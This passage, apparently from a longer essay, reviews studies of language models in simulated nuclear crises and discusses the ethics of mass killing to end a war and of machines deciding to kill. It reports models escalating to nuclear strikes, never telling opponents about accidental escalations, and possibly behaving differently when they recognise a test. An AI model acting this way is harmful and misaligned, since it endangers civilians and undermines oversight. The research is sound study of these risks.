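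The simulations show what could happen if a government gave a model a simpler goal, such as holding the most territory. A human leader with that order might still decide that the territory wasn't worth a nuclear war. The models wrote at length about the danger of nuclear war but never surrendered to avoid it.

### What a deadline did

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other twelve stopped at a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but won three-quarters of them when there was one. Claude won every game without a deadline and lost most of the games with one.

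GPT-5.2 won because it became far more aggressive. In a typical game without a deadline, its highest action scored 175, which meant moving nuclear weapons forward, compared with 900 in a typical game with a deadline. It reached the tactical nuclear level in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. In a contest over mineral rights, it was behind on the last turn and wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then launched a limited strike and won.

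A system ordered to end a war quickly works under a deadline. If its goal is peace by the end of the month, a negotiation that would succeed in three months counts as a failure, just like losing the war. A government could leave out the time limit, but it usually uses such a weapon because it doesn't want to wait.

The games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios than the games without them. In one, only decisive nuclear action could save the country, and in another, defeat would mean the end of its independence. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. He notes that GPT-5.2 held back in the first of these scenarios when there was no enforced deadline, which suggests that the time limit mattered. A better test would run each scenario many times with and without a deadline.

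### Accidents, forecasts and threats

Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, even just a public warning, the simulation had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe. This happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The simulation told only the model whose action had been replaced. The instructions prompted that model to consider telling its opponent, but no model did, and the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

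In one of its accidents, GPT-5.2 had chosen several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, but the simulation turned them into an attack on the enemy's cities. Even if the machine in Case D chose a small strike, a technical fault or a misunderstanding could make it much larger, and the enemy would see only the larger strike.

Case D also depends on predicting how the enemy will respond to a launch. Claude forecast its opponents' next moves most accurately, with an average error of 85 points, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. But the largest errors came at the most important moments. In one 12-turn game, Claude had nearly won by turn 11 and wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve might be cracking. It predicted that GPT-5.2 would set off a nuclear weapon as a demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy Claude's cities, and won.

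The commitment argument assumes that an opponent will yield if it believes a threat. The models issued 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and their opponents de-escalated on the next turn only 27% of the time. When two copies of Claude faced each other, both had a strong record of doing what they said, yet they escalated to nuclear weapons by turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7. Human governments might respond differently, but a state that automates its threats may face an opponent that has also automated its response.

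### One question at a time

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less support for nuclear weapons when they asked models for one recommendation at a time. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about how far a nuclear-armed country should escalate a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers put different real countries into each scenario and sometimes added a sentence or two of pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each of eight models every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers.

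In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, and threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

Jensen and colleagues consider the low rate of nuclear use consistent with the *nuclear taboo*, the norm against using nuclear weapons that has held since 1945. Payne found that the taboo did little to restrain his models. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Payne counted games, whereas Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A game gives both sides many chances to use a nuclear weapon, and it counts as nuclear use if either side does so once.

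The machine in Case D would also make decisions throughout a war, so even a low rate of recommending nuclear use may add up to a significant risk. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use in 1.9% of its answers, the highest rate of the eight models. If a system launched with that probability each day, independently of other days, the chance of at least one launch in 30 days would be 44%. The true figure could be much lower, because the days of a real war are not independent and most would resemble the milder scenarios.

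The models were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, did this for 42%. Engineers could reduce the inconsistency by running a model a hundred times and taking the most common answer, but that answer could still be wrong. In the escalation scenarios, Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

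On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference may partly reflect real policy, since some countries threaten to use nuclear weapons early in a war and others promise never to use them first. Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased DeepSeek's rate by 8.3 percentage points, GPT-5.2's by 4.2 and GLM's by 4.1, but made no statistically clear difference to the other five.

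Models that were cautious on one subject weren't always cautious on another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it advised against cooperating on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

### Launch rates in English and Japanese

The language a prompt is written in can change whether a model recommends a nuclear launch. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a ten-round contest for a resource. Alpha had nuclear weapons ready to fire. Its rival, Beta, had none and could not retaliate, so a launch guaranteed victory. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran the prompt 30 times for every combination of model, scenario and language.

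| Model | Alpha losing: English / Japanese | Tied: English / Japanese | Alpha winning: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

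The other four models behaved more like GPT-5.2 and launched in at least two-thirds of runs whatever the language. They did this even when Alpha was far ahead and would have won without a strike.

Touchent then tested whether the language of the prompt or the language of the model's reasoning affected the launch rate. With Alpha winning, Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when an English prompt told it to think in English, and in 37% when the same prompt told it to think in Japanese. When both the prompt and the reasoning were in Japanese, it launched in 7%. Surprisingly, the instruction to think in English itself raised the rate, since Claude Sonnet launched in only 40% of runs without it.

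Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons discusses their victims more than English writing does. When Claude Sonnet reasoned in Japanese, it often brought up civilian deaths or the moral consequences of a strike, although the prompt mentioned neither. Some English answers did too. When Alpha was winning, 1 of the 13 English answers that used moral language recommended a launch, compared with 11 of the 17 that didn't use it. The model produces its reasons and its decision together, so this doesn't prove that the moral language caused the restraint. Claude Opus translated the prompts and may have introduced differences in meaning.

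Touchent deliberately left out the most important consideration, the number of deaths. The designers of Case D would tell their machine to count deaths, but they might not realize that their choice of working language could also affect when it launches.

GPT-5.2 was tested in all three of these 2026 experiments. It recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers to the benchmark's escalation scenarios, reached the tactical nuclear level in 64% of Payne's games, and launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of Touchent's contest. A government that saw only the first result might think the model was very cautious.

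### Making a model less aggressive

Elbaum and Panter think warnings about escalation are overdone, because users can reduce it with little effort. They used a small model, Mistral-7B, to repeat the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' game, which starts with no crisis under way. They then tried two kinds of change, lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's wording is, and adding a few sentences to its instructions. They ran each version ten times and scored how far the countries escalated.

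| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to balance objectives and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

A 50-word summary of research on escalation helped much less, with a reduction of 8%. The instruction to consider de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks, but the ten original games had included only about six, so this could partly be luck. Even with the best changes, the countries escalated over the 14 days.

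Elbaum and Panter chose Mistral-7B as a hard test because its developer had done less to train it to avoid harmful answers than developers of larger models usually do. They acknowledge that one model is not enough to generalise from, and they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time against the other models, so a military that wants to win may not choose the calmest settings.

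An instruction can also have the opposite effect, as Touchent's request to think in English did. In Case D, the government at war would write the instructions. An escalation score does not measure whether an attack is legal. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts Rivera and colleagues' game to examine legal risk and moral harm as well.

### Comparison with human players

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of MBA students at American universities. The students had taken part in four exercises on the Arctic, the Middle East, US–China tensions over Taiwan, and a wildfire in the United States. Each group represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action from lists of three to six. The researchers gave the models the same briefings and lists.

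In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time, and Gemini and Claude matched them most often. Only three of the exercises had a second round, where agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Picking at random from three to six options would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time, so the models did about as well as chance in that round.

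Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round, with the students somewhere in the middle of the models' range. The models' explanations still emphasized stability, coordination and reducing risk, so an official who read only the explanations could easily have missed the escalation.

Students may not decide as generals would, and a model that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong. Lamparth and colleagues' comparison with experts is more relevant, but it used models from 2024 or earlier. Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues did not give their scenarios to people, so it is hard to know whether the models escalated more than political leaders would have in the same position.

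### Why a simulation may mislead

The models were playing characters. Payne's briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, with a high tolerance for risk, so a model that behaved erratically in that role may have been following the briefing. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own pattern of behaviour. This is good evidence that the models differ from each other, but it doesn't show that any of them would have been as aggressive with a different briefing. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), another study of this kind, does not claim that a model's behaviour directly mirrors that of real leaders or states.

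A model may also recognise that it is in a test. Touchent told the models in the prompt that the task was an academic simulation. When Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer, but all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. These experiments can't show whether a model that launches in a game would refuse in a real war, or whether one that behaves carefully in a safety test would stay careful afterwards.

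None of the experiments tested the calculation in Case D, which compares the deaths from a launch with the deaths from continuing the war. Whether anyone can forecast those deaths reliably is a separate problem. A state would also probably give its system classified intelligence, special training and detailed rules, and Jensen and colleagues warn that such a system may behave differently from the ordinary models they tested. *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, objects to commentary that treats Payne's study as proof that military AI will necessarily create new paths to escalation, and points out that Payne was more cautious than most of the headlines.

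Developers have since released newer models, which could be more or less restrained. Companies also update models without announcing it, so Touchent warns that the exact launch rates may be impossible to reproduce. A government that used such a model in a weapon would need to keep the same version or repeat its tests after every change.

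## Killing many people to stop a war

A state that kills tens of thousands of civilians to end a war can defend itself by pointing to the larger number who would have died if the war had gone on. This is a *lesser-evil argument*, which claims that a normally forbidden killing is permissible because it prevents much greater harm. It has four premises:

1. The strike will end the war.
2. Fewer people will die in total than if the war goes on.
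3. No less harmful means would end it.
4. If the first three premises are true, the state may kill people who are not *liable to attack*. These are people who have done nothing, such as fighting in the war, that removes their protection.

The first three premises are predictions, while the fourth is a moral claim that no prediction can prove. The argument needs all four.

### The arithmetic of a strike

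Suppose a strike would kill 50,000 people, and the rest of the war would kill 300,000. If the strike has a chance q of ending the war at once, and the war otherwise continues as before, the expected number of deaths with the strike is 50,000 + (1 − q) × 300,000. This equals the 300,000 deaths expected without the strike when q is one-sixth, or about 17%. If q is 50%, the strike saves 100,000 lives on average.

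A strike can also start a larger war, for example by bringing in an ally of the enemy. Suppose such an escalation would kill another 5 million people.

| Chance of escalation | Expected deaths from escalation | Chance of ending the war needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17% |
| 1% | 50,000 | 33% |
| 2% | 100,000 | 50% |
| 5% | 250,000 | 100% |

With a 5% chance of escalation, the strike gains nothing even if it is certain to end the original war. The case for it therefore depends on whether the risk is closer to 1% or 5%, which no government could measure from experience, because the only nuclear attacks in history were on a country that had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally.

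### Whether the bomb made Japan surrender

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, and on Nagasaki on August 9. Japan offered to surrender on August 10. Henry Stimson, who was the American Secretary of War at the time, defended the bombings in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947). He had believed that only "a tremendous shock" would get a genuine surrender from Japan's emperor and his military advisers, and that it would save many times more lives, American and Japanese, than it took.

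Stimson's article replied to critics of the bombing. According to the history site Bunk, McGeorge Bundy, the son of Stimson's assistant, wrote most of the text, and General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, was among the officials who edited it.

The timing fits Stimson's account, but the Soviet Union also declared war on Japan on August 8 and invaded Japanese-held Manchuria within hours. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argued in *Racing the Enemy* (2005) that Soviet entry into the war mattered more than the bomb, because Japan's leaders had been counting on Moscow to mediate a peace. Other historians, including Sadao Asada and Richard Frank, give the bomb more weight. Asada argued that the bomb let the army accept surrender without admitting that it had lost on the battlefield.

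The emperor's statements support both sides. His broadcast to the nation on August 15 mentioned a new and cruel bomb but not the Soviet attack, while his message to his troops two days later mentioned the Soviet attack but not the bomb. The case that the second bomb led to the surrender is weaker. Japan's war council was already debating surrender when news of Nagasaki arrived, and the news did not break its deadlock.

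If the surrender required both the bomb and the invasion, the bomb alone might have failed. Even if Hiroshima counts as a clear success, one success in one attempt is very weak evidence, since a method that works only 5% of the time would succeed on its first attempt 1 time in 20. It is too little evidence to determine whether a similar strike today would pass the 17% mark.

Conventional bombing of civilians has a much longer record but, as described earlier, it has rarely made a government yield.

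### Whether fewer people died

Stimson wrote that he had received an estimate of over a million casualties, among American forces alone, from an invasion of Japan. Military casualties include the wounded and missing, though readers often take the figure to mean a million deaths. The historian Barton Bernstein challenged the popular version in *A Postwar Myth* (1986). He drew on a June 1945 planning paper, which estimated that landings in southern Kyushu and then near Tokyo would cause 193,500 American casualties, including 40,000 deaths. At the same ratio, a million casualties would include about 210,000 deaths.

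Other historians reply that the June estimate was soon out of date. American codebreakers found that Japan was sending far more troops to Kyushu than the planners had assumed. D. M. Giangreco has defended the higher figures. A study for the War Department in July 1945 estimated 400,000 to 800,000 possible American deaths. Military staffs with good information made these estimates for the same invasion within weeks of each other, yet they differ by a factor of up to 20.

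The second premise may still hold despite this dispute, because it concerns deaths on all sides. The two bombs killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of 1945. In the battle for Okinawa that spring, more than ten Japanese soldiers and civilians died for every American. At that ratio, even the low estimate of 40,000 American deaths would mean more than 400,000 Japanese deaths. People in China and Southeast Asia were also dying under Japanese occupation.

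The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought the bombing was murder, but she accepted this part of Stimson's case. In *Mr. Truman's Degree* (1956), a pamphlet against Oxford's plan to give President Truman an honorary degree, she agreed that the bombs "pretty certainly" saved a huge number of lives, "given the conditions". She meant that the Allies would otherwise have invaded, but she objected to the conditions themselves.

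### Whether anything less would have worked

A strike can kill fewer people than an invasion and still kill far more than some third option. *Four Days in May* questions whether the choice was only between invasion and the bomb, as Stimson and other defenders of the bombing described it after the war. The Allies could also have demonstrated the bomb on an uninhabited area, waited for the Soviet attack, kept up the blockade and ordinary bombing, or offered better terms.

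Stimson's advisory committee considered and rejected a demonstration. The bomb might have failed to explode, the United States had very few bombs, and the committee doubted that a demonstration would make Japan surrender. Its panel of physicists, which included Robert Oppenheimer, saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would probably have surrendered before November 1945 without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or an invasion, but historians have since questioned whether its evidence supports this. A longer blockade might have been no less harmful, since it worked partly by starving people. One night of firebombing in Tokyo in March 1945 had killed roughly as many people as the bomb on Hiroshima.

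Anscombe concentrated on the Allies' demand for unconditional surrender. She called their insistence on it "the root of all evil", because a state with an unlimited aim can rule out every peace short of total victory and then claim that it has no choice. She thought the Japanese were desperate enough to accept the Allies' final demand, but that they feared it would allow their emperor to be removed. Stimson himself had advised Truman in July 1945 that Japan would be more likely to accept if the Allies said they did not rule out keeping the dynasty, but the final demand omitted this statement.

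After the bombings, Truman signalled that the emperor could stay. Hirohito later said that he would otherwise have continued the war, according to *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017). This counts against the first premise as well as the third, because it suggests that two atomic bombs would not have ended the war without a concession.

Stimson replied that the Japanese approaches to Moscow were vague and would have let Japan keep important conquered areas. A milder peace might also have left the army in power to start another war. These are serious reasons, and a government that had been fighting Japan since Pearl Harbor was entitled to weigh them. But they concern how good the peace would have been, so they don't show that the bomb was the only way to stop the killing.

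The example shows how much an untried alternative can matter. Suppose the sides could negotiate for three more months, with a 40% chance of success, while continued fighting would kill 30,000 of the 300,000. If the talks fail, the state can still strike.

| Chance that the strike ends the war | Expected deaths if it strikes now | Expected deaths if it talks first |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50,000 | 60,000 |
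| 50% | 200,000 | 141,000 |

On this arithmetic, a leader who is certain the strike will work should strike now, but one who thinks the odds are even should talk first. Overconfidence about the first premise therefore also makes the third premise look stronger than it is.

The rule in Case D compares a launch only with continued fighting. The machine would therefore launch even when a settlement could end the war with fewer deaths, unless its designers also told it to look for one.

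### Killing as a means and killing as a side effect

Anscombe's main objection would stand even if Stimson were right about every fact. She held that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to an end is always murder, and that no number of lives saved can justify it. By "innocent" she meant people who are neither fighting nor supplying the fighters with the means to fight, regardless of their personal guilt. A conscript who hates the war is not innocent, even when he is asleep in camp, but he becomes innocent when he surrenders. A farmer is innocent even though his wheat may feed the army.

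On this view, the drone swarm's attacks in Case B require a lesser-evil justification when they deliberately target civilians or soldiers trying to surrender, but not when they target soldiers still fighting for an unjust aggressor.

Anscombe was not a pacifist, and she accepted that a state may bomb a munitions factory even if it is certain that some civilians nearby will die. The distinction comes from the *doctrine of double effect*, which permits an action with a good and a bad effect if it meets these conditions:

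- The action is not wrong in itself.
- The person intends only the good effect. The bad one is neither the goal nor the means of reaching it.
- The good effect is important enough to outweigh the bad one.

When a bomber destroys a munitions factory, the raid succeeds even if everyone living nearby survives. At Hiroshima, the shock was supposed to come from destroying a city full of people. Stimson's committee had recommended targeting a war plant surrounded by houses and other buildings "most susceptible to damage", so harming the neighbourhood was part of the plan.

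The cyber attack in Case C could fall on either side of this line, even if the software were identical. If a state cuts the enemy's power to silence its command posts, and patients die because hospital generators fail, their deaths are a side effect. If it cuts the power so that civilians will suffer until their government gives in, their suffering is the means.

Critics find it odd that the permissibility of an attack should depend on the attacker's intentions, since the victims die either way. Intentions are also easy to redescribe. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that a bomber who wants to demoralise the enemy needs the civilians only to *seem* dead until the war is over, so he could claim that their actual deaths are a side effect. Anscombe rejected this kind of excuse, writing that someone who can reach a target only by attacking something that includes large numbers of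 innocent people can't very well say that they died by accident. She added that causing deaths as a side effect can also be murder if the person responsible is unscrupulous about them. Her example, from a Dutch reader's letter, was the British bombing of the dykes in Zeeland, which trapped some retreating Germans and drowned civilians.

### Nagel and Walzer on the limits of the ban

Thomas Nagel suggested in *War and Massacre* (1972) that the reason for such a prohibition is that anyone who attacks a person should be able to justify the attack to that person. A soldier can tell an enemy who is shooting at him, "I am firing back to stop you." But someone bombing Hiroshima could tell a child there only that burning her will give her government a reason to surrender. Nagel argued that this justification is addressed to the rest of the world rather than to her, because nothing about her makes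 her a proper target.

He did not think this settled every case. He wrote that if keeping to the rule would lead to a great enough disaster, every available choice might be wrong. Anscombe rejected that possibility. In a passage quoted in Patheos' *Anscombe on War and Double Effect*, she argued that a person who refuses to do something wicked does not murder those who die as a result, if their deaths were neither the aim nor the means.

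In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argued that a state may deliberately attack civilians only in a *supreme emergency*, when the danger is both imminent and of an extraordinary kind, such as the enslavement or extermination of a people. He thought Britain met this test for a time after the fall of France in 1940, when it faced Nazi conquest and bombers were its only means of attacking Germany. He did not think it met the test later in the war, when Britain had powerful allies and Germany was losing. He also argued that leaders who order such attacks do wrong and must bear the guilt, even in a supreme emergency.

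The bombing of Hiroshima fails Walzer's test because by August 1945 Japan could not threaten the United States with anything like Nazi conquest. Walzer argued that the Americans should have negotiated. Most uses of the weapons in the four reference cases would also fail, because wanting to shorten a war is not an emergency of this kind. A state facing extermination could pass, but its enemy would probably be strong enough to retaliate. The weakness of the exception is that the threatened government decides whether it applies, and leaders in most long wars have told their people that everything is at stake.

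### The consequentialist reply

Consequentialists judge an action by its results, so they think these distinctions leave out the people who die when a state refuses to act. If the strike in the example is certain to work, refusing it lets 300,000 people die instead of 50,000. Many of those 300,000 are children too, and nobody can justify their deaths to them either. Suppose everyone at risk had to choose a policy before learning where they would be living during the war. Each would be more likely to survive if the state struck, so each would have a reason to agree to the strike.

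This is the best argument for the fourth premise, and an absolute prohibition looks hard to defend as the numbers grow. If killing one innocent person would save a hundred million, few people would refuse. But accepting this case shows only that the prohibition has a limit, and the strike in the example may fall far short of it. That strike saves 6q people for each one it kills, which is six if it is certain to work and three if the odds are even. Someone who thinks a state may kill innocent people only to save at least ten times as many would reject the strike even if it were certain to work.

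The total of 300,000 also doesn't show how many of the dead would be civilians. Suppose 240,000 would be soldiers and 60,000 civilians, and the 50,000 people killed by the strike would all be civilians. Even if the strike worked, it would save a net 10,000 civilian lives. A consequentialist may count a conscript's life the same as anyone else's, and that view has some merit. Most of the just war tradition rejects it, because it regards soldiers as legitimate targets in a way that civilians aren't.

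Many consequentialists would support a strict ban anyway. A government deciding whether to bomb a city is usually angry and badly informed, and it values its own people's lives more than the enemy's. If every government may attack when it predicts that attacking will do more good than harm, many will attack because of bad predictions. A strict ban could save more lives than judging each case separately, even if it occasionally forbids a strike that would have done good.

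### What people say they would accept

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, tested whether Americans would support a choice like Truman's in a modern war. In 2015, they surveyed a representative sample using a mock news article in which Iran responds to sanctions by attacking an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 people, the same number as at Pearl Harbor (The National Interest, *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*). After a long war, the United States can either keep fighting on the ground until it takes Tehran, losing 20,000 more American soldiers, or bomb Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city.

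The Journalist's Resource gives the number of participants as 780. Different groups read about different strikes.

| Strike on Mashhad | Iranian civilians killed | Participants who preferred the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 48% |

Raising the hypothetical number of civilian deaths twentyfold reduced support for the nuclear strike by only about eight percentage points. More people were willing to back the strike if the president had already decided on it. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that the most shocking result was that 60% would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to prevent an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers.

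People who preferred these strikes did not necessarily accept the lesser-evil argument. Killing 100,000 people to save 20,000 lowers the total only if the invasion would also have killed more than 80,000 Iranians. For the larger strike to lower the total, the invasion would have had to kill nearly 2 million Iranians. Participants may have assumed heavy Iranian losses, but the reasons they gave suggest that many valued American lives more than Iranian ones. Most supporters mentioned saving American lives or ending the war quickly, and some described Iranian civilians as culpable or less than human. Support was 67% among people who favoured the death penalty and 32% among those who opposed it.

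Sagan and Valentino also offered some participants a deal resembling the terms Japan received. Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, could stay on as a spiritual leader without political power and would not be prosecuted for war crimes. Preble reports that 41.1% chose this deal and 40.3% still chose the nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. The deal would have spared both the soldiers and the city, so those who chose the strike could not have appealed to the third premise.

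Later research is somewhat more encouraging. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Carpenter and Montgomery repeated a key question from the survey with variations and concluded that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life. According to UMass Amherst, over 80% of their participants agreed that civilians should never be the object of attack in war. Participants were much less likely to support the strike if the researchers had first asked them to think about law and ethics.

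In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues used a similar scenario in online surveys of 2,957 Americans in 2024. The sample was balanced by party and sex but not fully representative. About 70% of all choices favored continuing the ground war. Support for a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians rose from 14% when respondents saw no figure for American deaths to 50% when they saw a prediction of 40,000.

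The researchers then asked one group to choose between the ground war and a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million people, and 27.6% preferred the strike. When the researchers added a strike that would kill 100,000, total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40%. Of the people who had at first rejected a nuclear attack, 169 switched to the smaller strike, which one of them described as "kind of like a bargain".

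Nothing about the ground war had changed, and the smaller strike would still have killed far more people than the predicted American losses. It looked like the lesser evil because it was presented alongside a larger strike. Planners could unintentionally produce the same effect in a president's briefing, and so could software that lists and ranks ways to attack. But in the group that started with the smaller strike, adding the larger one barely changed total support, which went from 31.6% to 32.2%.

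### Which premises AI could strengthen

AI could help most with the physical part of the second premise. Software can estimate how many people a blast would kill or how a power failure would spread, and engineers can check parts of these estimates against tests and past disasters. AI would have much more trouble forecasting deaths in a war that continues, because the number depends on how long two governments choose to fight. The first premise also depends on what the enemy chooses. In Payne's simulated crises, the models made their largest forecasting errors at the most important moments.

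On the third premise, AI might find less harmful options, such as a more precise attack or terms that both sides could accept, but every such option is a reason against the mass killing. A state whose software can locate the enemy's missile launchers has less excuse for destroying a city. AI cannot support the fourth premise, because even a perfect forecast would not resolve the disagreement between Anscombe and the consequentialists.

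Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, doubts that AI can help much with the predictions either. He examines a traditional rule of just war theory, that a state should not go to war without a reasonable prospect of success. Someone has to define success before a machine can calculate its probability, and there is no common scale for measuring it. For Ukraine, success could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent country. A program can compare numbers of tanks and aircraft, but Renic argues that wars are also decided by will, morale and luck, which are hard to measure.

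The strike in the example has the same problem, because "ending the war" could mean a ceasefire, a surrender or a lasting settlement. In April 2026, a program would have recorded the bombing of Iran as a success if its criterion was a ceasefire, but as a failure if it was a lasting settlement.

Renic's larger worry is that relying on calculation makes leaders more likely to ask the wrong question. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics such as enemy deaths and underestimated how long the other side would keep fighting. In Libya in 2011, a program would surely have predicted correctly that NATO would win, but the country collapsed afterwards. Renic also warns of *action bias*, the tendency to prefer doing something to doing nothing. His example is football goalkeepers who dive for a penalty when they might do better to stand still.

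People have to make these forecasts anyway, and they make them badly. Renic concedes this and calls the human record "dismal". Leaders have regularly overestimated their chances of victory and underestimated the losses, and some have gone to war out of fear or for revenge. In February 2022, Western and Russian experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. To be useful here, a program only has to forecast better than the people it advises, and Renic accepts that it might help them recognise wars they can't win.

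The reply works best for forecasts that analysts can check often, such as whether a town will fall within a week. Strikes that kill tens of thousands of people to end a war are too rare to test forecasts this way, so a program would have to learn from the same disputed history, including Hiroshima, that people rely on. Its answer might still influence a cabinet more than a general's guess would, because "a 34% chance of surrender" sounds like a measurement.

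Biggar (2023), in *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, objects to programming a weapon never to risk more than a certain number of civilian lives, because he thinks no single number is right for every situation. An acceptable risk depends on how important the objective is, whether a safer method exists and what the political consequences would be. Biggar accepts that a grave enough threat could justify the risk of using autonomous weapons. But he argues that the people who release them must first consider the worst that could happen, and should accept defeat if the harm would be too great.

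A forecast is more useful for stopping a strike than for justifying one, because the case for the strike depends on all three factual premises, and good reason to doubt any one of them is enough to reject it. If each premise independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only about 51%. Better software that raised each chance to 90% would bring this to 73%, which still leaves more than a one in four chance that the state would kill 50,000 people on a false premise.

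## Moral objections to a machine making the decision

In one hypothetical case, a general orders a strike that kills 50,000 people. In another, a machine orders the same strike, which hits the same places with the same weapons and kills the same people. The general and the machine were equally likely to make a mistake. If the machine's strike is still morally worse, neither speed nor accuracy can explain why, so it must matter in itself who decides.

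In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Asaro (2012) makes the same distinction between whether a machine could make decisions about killing well enough, which engineers could in principle test, and whether it ought to make them at all. Critics who think it ought not to mostly appeal to dignity, moral reasons or mercy. Their objections are separate from the lesser-evil argument because they could apply even to a strike that a human would be right to order.

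### Dignity

The dignity objection has four premises:

1. Nobody may kill a person unless someone has considered whether that person's life should be taken.
2. Considering this requires an understanding of what a life is.
3. A machine has no such understanding.
4. When a machine decides, no human considers the death either.

Human Rights Watch defends the third premise by arguing that machines are not living beings, and adds that their algorithms reduce people to data points. Asaro compares the objection to the right to due process. Someone facing a court can question whether a rule fits the case and appeal to another human being's understanding. He thinks this matters even though human judges make mistakes, and that a machine would not be an acceptable replacement however well it performed. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, called the use of unmanned systems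 to deliver force an "affront to human dignity". According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapon systems: a threat to human dignity?* (2018), he was writing about law enforcement, where police may kill far less freely than soldiers in a war.

Asaro's standard also rules out many human decisions. He requires the person who decides to have enough time, training and information, and to be accountable for the result. An officer in Case A who approves a list of targets without reading the evidence would not meet this standard.

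Critics reply that killing with ordinary weapons shows no respect either. An artillery crew that shells a wood at night doesn't know who is in it, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If the shell doesn't violate a soldier's dignity, it is hard to see why a drone would. Defenders of the objection can answer that the crew's commander decided to shell that wood at that hour, whereas nobody decides when or where the swarm in Case B will attack. Many people also object to mines. But the swarm, unlike a shell, examines each soldier before attacking, and it would be odd if looking more closely at a person showed less respect.

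Robert Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* tries to explain why it might. Sparrow accepts that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit. He builds on Nagel's idea that attackers should be able to justify an attack to the person they are attacking. On this view, even enemies who kill each other have a relationship as persons, which a machine can't have. This answers the comparison with artillery only if the gunner, who never sees the people in the wood, also has such a relationship with them.

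The objection is weaker in Case D, because a human who orders the destruction of a city doesn't consider its inhabitants one by one either. Those deaths are undignified mostly because of the choice of target. But a human leader could still consider whether so many people should die at all, and letting a machine decide would remove that consideration.

More deaths make the wrong greater, but they don't make the objection stronger relative to the value of saving lives. Suppose someone thinks that a death a machine decides on is as bad as 1.1 deaths a human decides on. The machine's strike is then preferable if it kills at least about 9% fewer people (1 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 0.91), whether the human's strike would kill 100 people or 50,000. Asaro would reject this calculation because he doesn't think better results can compensate for the loss of human judgement.

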